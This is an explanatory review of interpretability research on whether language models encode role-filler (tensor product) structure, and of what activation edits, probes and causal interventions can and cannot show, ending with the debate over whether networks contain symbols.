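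Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, read pairs of concepts from language models with a different kind of binding. They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random code of 4,096 entries, all either 1 or −1. To bind two concepts, they multiply the codes entry by entry. The analogy "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to peso" becomes

sign(Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso)

where ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product and the sign function turns the sum back into ones and minus ones. Multiplying a code by itself gives all ones, so multiplying the whole expression by Mexico recovers an approximate code for peso. Since Mexico ⊙ peso equals peso ⊙ Mexico, the code records that the two belong together but not which of them is the country.

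A trained converter network turns the language model's activations into such codes. Averaged over six language models, the closest concept was correct for 83 per cent of analogies, compared with 8 per cent when the researchers scrambled the activations of one model. But the test analogies used the same word pairs as the training data, in a different wording. A converter that had learned that the peso belongs to Mexico might need to detect only one of the two, so the binding could come from the converter instead of the language model.

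The main method doesn't edit activations because it can't convert a code back into an activation. In a preliminary experiment, Bronzini and colleagues trained a second network that converts in both directions and used it to change the language of the output. They removed the direction for one language from the activation and added the direction for another. Across pairs of different languages, between 20 and 96 per cent of outputs were in the intended language. These edits change a single concept and involve no binding, and they may also alter other content. In the only example the researchers give, a French fragment about a place in Utah led to a Spanish sentence about a village on the Costa del Sol.

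## What a successful edit proves

The claim that networks use role-filler structure rests on four kinds of result. The table shows what each rules out and what it leaves open.

| Result | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe or decoder recovers the words and their positions | The activation lacks this information | The model may never use it |
| The model still answers correctly from fitted vectors | The fit omits something that the answer requires | The vectors for single pairs may be wrong, and the fit may contain things the model ignores |
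| Exchanging one pair's vector changes the answer as predicted | The parts have no separate effects | The model may store each pair as a unit |
| The fit works for pairs that the researchers withheld | Unrelated vectors for each pair are the whole explanation | The model may also add something specific to each pair, or bind pairs by a different rule |

### Present in the activation but unused

Decoding is the weakest of these, and Darade and Thorat (2026) give a clear example of why in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the correct answer is the remainder when N / B^D, rounded down, is divided by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, 255 / 16 is about 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15. The models were right 99.83 per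 cent of the time on combinations of number and base that were absent from training.

The formula suggests that a model computes B^D and then N/B^D, and linear probes seemed to confirm this. A probe on the activation at the digit for D recovered B^D almost exactly and explained 96 per cent of the variance in N/B^D. A linear formula using only N, B and D explained 25 per cent of the variance in B^D and 50 per cent in N/B^D. Some of this information was easy to decode even before training, so a probe's success didn't always reflect something the model had learned.

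Darade and Thorat then replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from that activation with those from another prompt. Using a prompt with a different N or B never changed the answer, though a different N often should have if the output positions took the quotient N/B^D from there. When the other prompt had a different D, the model gave that prompt's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The output positions took only D from this activation, although the quotient was also available in it. The model may still compute the quotient at the output positions, whose calculations Darade and Thorat did not fully analyse.

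Replacing the whole activation would not have revealed this. If a researcher fitted the activation with one term each for N, B and D, the model would still answer correctly from the fitted vectors because they contain D, and the terms for N and B would seem to matter too. Editing the term for N in that activation alone would show that it has no effect.

In gpt-oss-20b, McCoy and colleagues usually edited every activation that should contain a trace of the word they were changing. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 * −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. They then repeated the experiments but edited only the activations at the word itself. Replacing a word or number worked almost as well as before, but moving one to a new position worked much less often. They conclude that the model stores a word's identity mostly at the word,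 and structure across many tokens. However, the traces at later tokens could still matter, because the model may update them when those tokens attend to the edited activation.

### What an intervention can support

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. For a model that refuses harmful requests, a claim at the lowest level is that its activations predict whether it will refuse. A claim at the second level is that changing the activations changes how often it refuses. A claim at the third level is about a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt it had complied with. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one.

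An intervention belongs to the second level. It shows that an edit has an effect under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the edit will work against new kinds of attack. For constituent surgery, the claim is that these edits usually have the predicted effect on the tested tasks and sentence patterns. The results don't show that gpt-oss-20b represents adjectives the same way when it reads a newspaper article.

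Joshi and colleagues consider claims at the third level largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems less of a problem for edits that someone has carried out, because a researcher can run the same sentence through the same network with and without the edit and compare the results. The problem remains for claims about edits or sentences that nobody has tried.

They also recommend stating which explanations the evidence can't distinguish, a set called an equivalence class. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no analysis of those texts can separate the two. Grammar and word order also coincide in sentences with a fixed pattern, so McCoy and colleagues needed crossed edits to separate them.

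### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect without changing anything the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that has three hidden numbers. For an input x, these are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals x. Only the third number passes the input on. The first has no effect on the output, and the second, which they call dormant, could have an effect but is always 0.

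Suppose a researcher wants the network to treat an input of 1 as a 5. Copying the third number from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. But a swap along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally also works. The activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5) differ by 4 in the first number and 0 in the second. The swap spreads this difference over both numbers, adding 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the third number, which normally determines the output, is still 1.

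Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They gave the model sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone, and it had to predict "Mary" as the next word. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encoded the order of the two names, so that swapping along it would make the model prefer "John". The table shows how much each swap reduced the gap between the two names' scores. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The middle column leaves out the part of the direction that the relevant later components ignore.

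| Place | Best direction | Without the ignored part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after that layer | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Swaps there had much the same effect in all three versions. Inside the layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the activation that can't influence the output by itself. Earlier research had also found that this layer contributed little to the task. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect.

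Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these cases illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation can include an ignored part. They apply the test from the middle column to the third number of the small network, which everyone agrees is the right one, and find that even this direction would count as an illusion. Without the ignored part, the third number's direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5.

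That result depends on leaving the new direction at its reduced length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the swap give 5. The same is true of the misleading direction, so both pass the rescaled test. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish between them in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden numbers makes the two directions trade places.

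Wu and colleagues also note that the swap inside GPT-2's layer changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model share this signal, and that three parts with effects this large would together change the answer. But copying the layer's whole activation moved the scores slightly in the wrong direction, so the layer probably doesn't normally convey the order of the names.

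Constituent surgery is less vulnerable to this problem because DISCOVER fits the activations that real inputs produce and doesn't search for directions that change the output. In the small network, the fitted difference between 1 and 5 would be (4, 0, 4), which doesn't change the dormant number. McCoy and colleagues also edit the activations between layers, where Makelov and colleagues consider such illusions less likely. But a small fitting error could still have a large effect if it lay in a dormant direction.

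### Activations outside the normal range

An edit may also produce an activation unlike any that the network computes by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain why this is common. Suppose the activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. All three methods they measured shifted the activations away from their natural distribution: adding average differences, as Feng and Steinhardt did with binding labels, using the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder, and a version of distributed alignment search.

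A shift away from the activations that real inputs produce is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, but it can be misleading if it activates a pathway that is inactive for real inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B using three hidden units, one of which is inactive for every real input. They added the average difference between the classes to each of two B inputs, and the network then classified both as A. But for one of them, the only active unit was that normally inactive one, so the edit had the expected result but revealed nothing about how the network normally recognises A. In an extended version, the same edited activation led to A in one context and to a third class, C, in another, although that context alone would not have led to C.

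They didn't test constituent surgery, but it could have the same problem, because an edited activation combines the fitted vector for the new sentence with the part of the old activation that the fit didn't explain. Each part comes from a plausible source, but the combination may never occur naturally, as with the two coordinates of the point outside the disc. Zhang and McCoy's fit left 26 per cent of the variance unexplained at gpt-oss-20b's full stops, so the mismatch there could be large.

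An edit is easy to check when the edited structure corresponds to a real sentence. A researcher can run the model on that sentence, measure how far its activations are from the edited ones, and look for later units that become active only after the edit. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting such differences and testing edits in several contexts.

Distributed alignment search also produced a smaller shift when its training included a term that pulls each edited activation towards the average of real activations with the intended values. In a language model, giving this term a small weight reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. In artificial tasks, mappings with smaller shifts also tended to work better on a group of classes that was absent from training. But a smaller shift doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways, since even a slight shift can activate one.

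### A mapping flexible enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to match a network's activations to a program's variables, but the underlying theory also allows non-linear mappings. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents that theory as a common language for interpretability, which needs to avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to how a model works. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the theory doesn't rule out such stories if the mapping can take any form. Under their assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can perfectly align any program for a task with any network that performs it.

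The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation in each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network has room for the program's variables in the right order. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently complicated mapping can then work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activation, compute what the program would output after a swap, and return an activation that leads to that output. The network only has to be able to produce the output, because the mapping has already computed what it should be.

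Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data, but their experiments show that this is possible in practice. They used the task with the two names and a program that checks which name is repeated. With a flexible mapping, swaps in language models with random parameters matched the program 100 per cent of the time on held-out examples, although these models can't do the task at all. Linear mappings came close only in a fully trained model.

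McCoy and colleagues give two answers to this kind of objection. First, a TPR is bilinear: its output is linear in the fillers when the roles are fixed, and vice versa. This leaves little freedom once the researcher has chosen a role scheme. Second, many sensible schemes fail, as counting from the left did for networks that reverse lists.

These answers apply better to the fitted vectors than to the role schemes. A role scheme is a program, and it can be arbitrarily complex. It could give every sentence its own set of roles, and the fit would then become a lookup table too. Tests on new inputs protect against this, because a role that occurs in only one sentence is useless for the next. All the schemes in these experiments reuse their roles across many inputs. But a scheme with 3,771 roles that encode the structure of a program leaves more room for the researcher's own analysis than one with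 21 list positions. An untrained copy of the model would be a useful baseline, as it was for Sutter and colleagues and for Darade and Thorat. If a role scheme explained the untrained model's activations equally well, the fit would provide little evidence about what training had produced.

### Several descriptions for the same edits

Even when a symbolic description fits a network under tight constraints, other descriptions may also fit, including some with simpler roles. For example, roles that specify an item's position from both ends of a list can fit a network that encodes position from only one end, as happened with the reversing network.

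The binding operation may differ too, since the major alternatives to the outer product are special cases of a TPR followed by a linear map. They belong to a family called vector symbolic architectures, which includes Multiply-Add-Permute, Binary Spatter Codes and Holographic Reduced Representations. To see how the map produces them, take a filler (a, b, c) and a role (x, y, z). Their outer product contains all nine products of one entry from each:

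| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ax | ay | az |
| b | bx | by | bz |
| c | cx | cy | cz |

Entry-by-entry multiplication, which Multiply-Add-Permute uses, gives (ax, by, cz). The linear map W can produce this by keeping the diagonal and discarding everything else. Holographic Reduced Representations use circular convolution, which gives

(ax + bz + cy, ay + bx + cz, az + by + cx)

W can produce this by adding up the nine products in groups of three.

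An edit subtracts the final vector for one pair and adds the final vector for another, so it gives the same result whichever of these operations the network uses. McCoy and colleagues accept this ambiguity and claim that networks bind fillers to roles by some kind of multiplication and then add the results. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, the experiments support an equivalence class but don't single out one member of it.

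A successful edit shows how the model uses the finished vector, but not how the earlier layers built it. Most networks have no component that computes a tensor product, and McCoy and colleagues don't suggest that these networks compute one in some hidden way. They compare their work to describing a bird's feather rather than explaining how feathers grow.

### In what sense the symbols are real

Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about whether neural networks contain symbols, and McCoy and colleagues discuss three positions.

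Eliminativists hold that neural networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind. In 2010, the psychologist James McClelland and colleagues called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". Eliminativists have a good argument against the new results. A short symbolic program could perform every task tested perfectly, so it is not surprising that symbols describe a network that has learned these tasks. Most language use also depends on vague associations and probabilities, which the experiments did not test. Even on these tasks, about one edit in ten failed, and the fit for arithmetic did not extend to new combinations.

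The success of constituent surgery is the strongest evidence in these experiments against eliminativism, at least for the tasks tested. On the eliminativist view, the word "clever" in the role of the subject's adjective might be like a weather front, a convenient summary of many small quantities. *Causal Abstraction* also compares neural networks to the weather, because both have huge numbers of interacting variables. But nobody can move a front by adding a calculated amount to the motion of every air molecule, while constituent surgery does something close to this with a word, and the model's output changes accordingly. A summary of the model's behaviour would not supply the thousands of exact amounts needed for such an edit.

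Implementationalists, including Jerry Fodor, Zenon Pylyshyn and Gary Marcus, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Edits to the letter-list networks almost always succeeded, which fits this view. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless reject it, partly because their 31 kinds of edit to gpt-oss-20b succeeded only 90.3 per cent of the time on average. They argue that a true symbol system would respond to its symbols more precisely.

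An implementationalist could reply that this figure depends on the quality of the edits as well as the nature of the network. An edit can fail because the fitted vectors are slightly off, the role scheme is wrong, or the model would have made a mistake on the new input anyway, and any of these could happen in a network with exact symbols. The differences between kinds of edit don't settle the matter. When the model was changing sentences to the present tense, moving an adjective worked 98 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for a relative clause and 89 per cent for a prepositional phrase. Clauses and phrases both involve many filler-role pairs, so small errors that add up with each pair can't easily explain why the phrases did worse.

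McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, the view Smolensky proposed in 1988 that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. The symbols are essential to explaining what the network does, but the explanation is never quite exact. They leave open what the limit is. It could involve more training, a larger network, higher numerical precision or less noise.

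Their most direct evidence is that the decoder for gpt-oss-20b's full stops did better with fitted vectors than with the real encodings. They attribute this to imperfect structure in the real encodings. The decoder had trained only on real encodings, so this result is good evidence that the structure is present in them.

The result is weaker evidence that the structure itself is approximate. The activation at a full stop has other purposes, such as helping to predict the next word. If the model stored an exact sum of filler-role pairs and then added unrelated information, that information would act as noise for the decoder, and the fitted vectors would be easier to decode because they leave it out. Implementationalists could accept this explanation without changing their view.

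The two views differ on what the remainder, the part the fit leaves out, should look like. If the symbols are exact and the rest is unrelated, the remainder should not depend on which words fill which roles. If the binding is approximate, the remainder for "clever doctor" should differ in some regular way from what one would expect from "clever" and "doctor" separately. McCoy and colleagues suspect that such deviations could help a network combine strict rules with statistical knowledge about particular words.

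Limitivism also implies that the deviations should shrink as a network approaches the relevant limit. A researcher could test this by fitting TPRs to the same model at different stages of training, or to models of different sizes. Sutter and colleagues found some evidence for this. In the largest model they tested, linear mappings matched the program better as training went on. But their program had only one internal variable, with two possible values, and a network can become more linear without becoming more symbolic.
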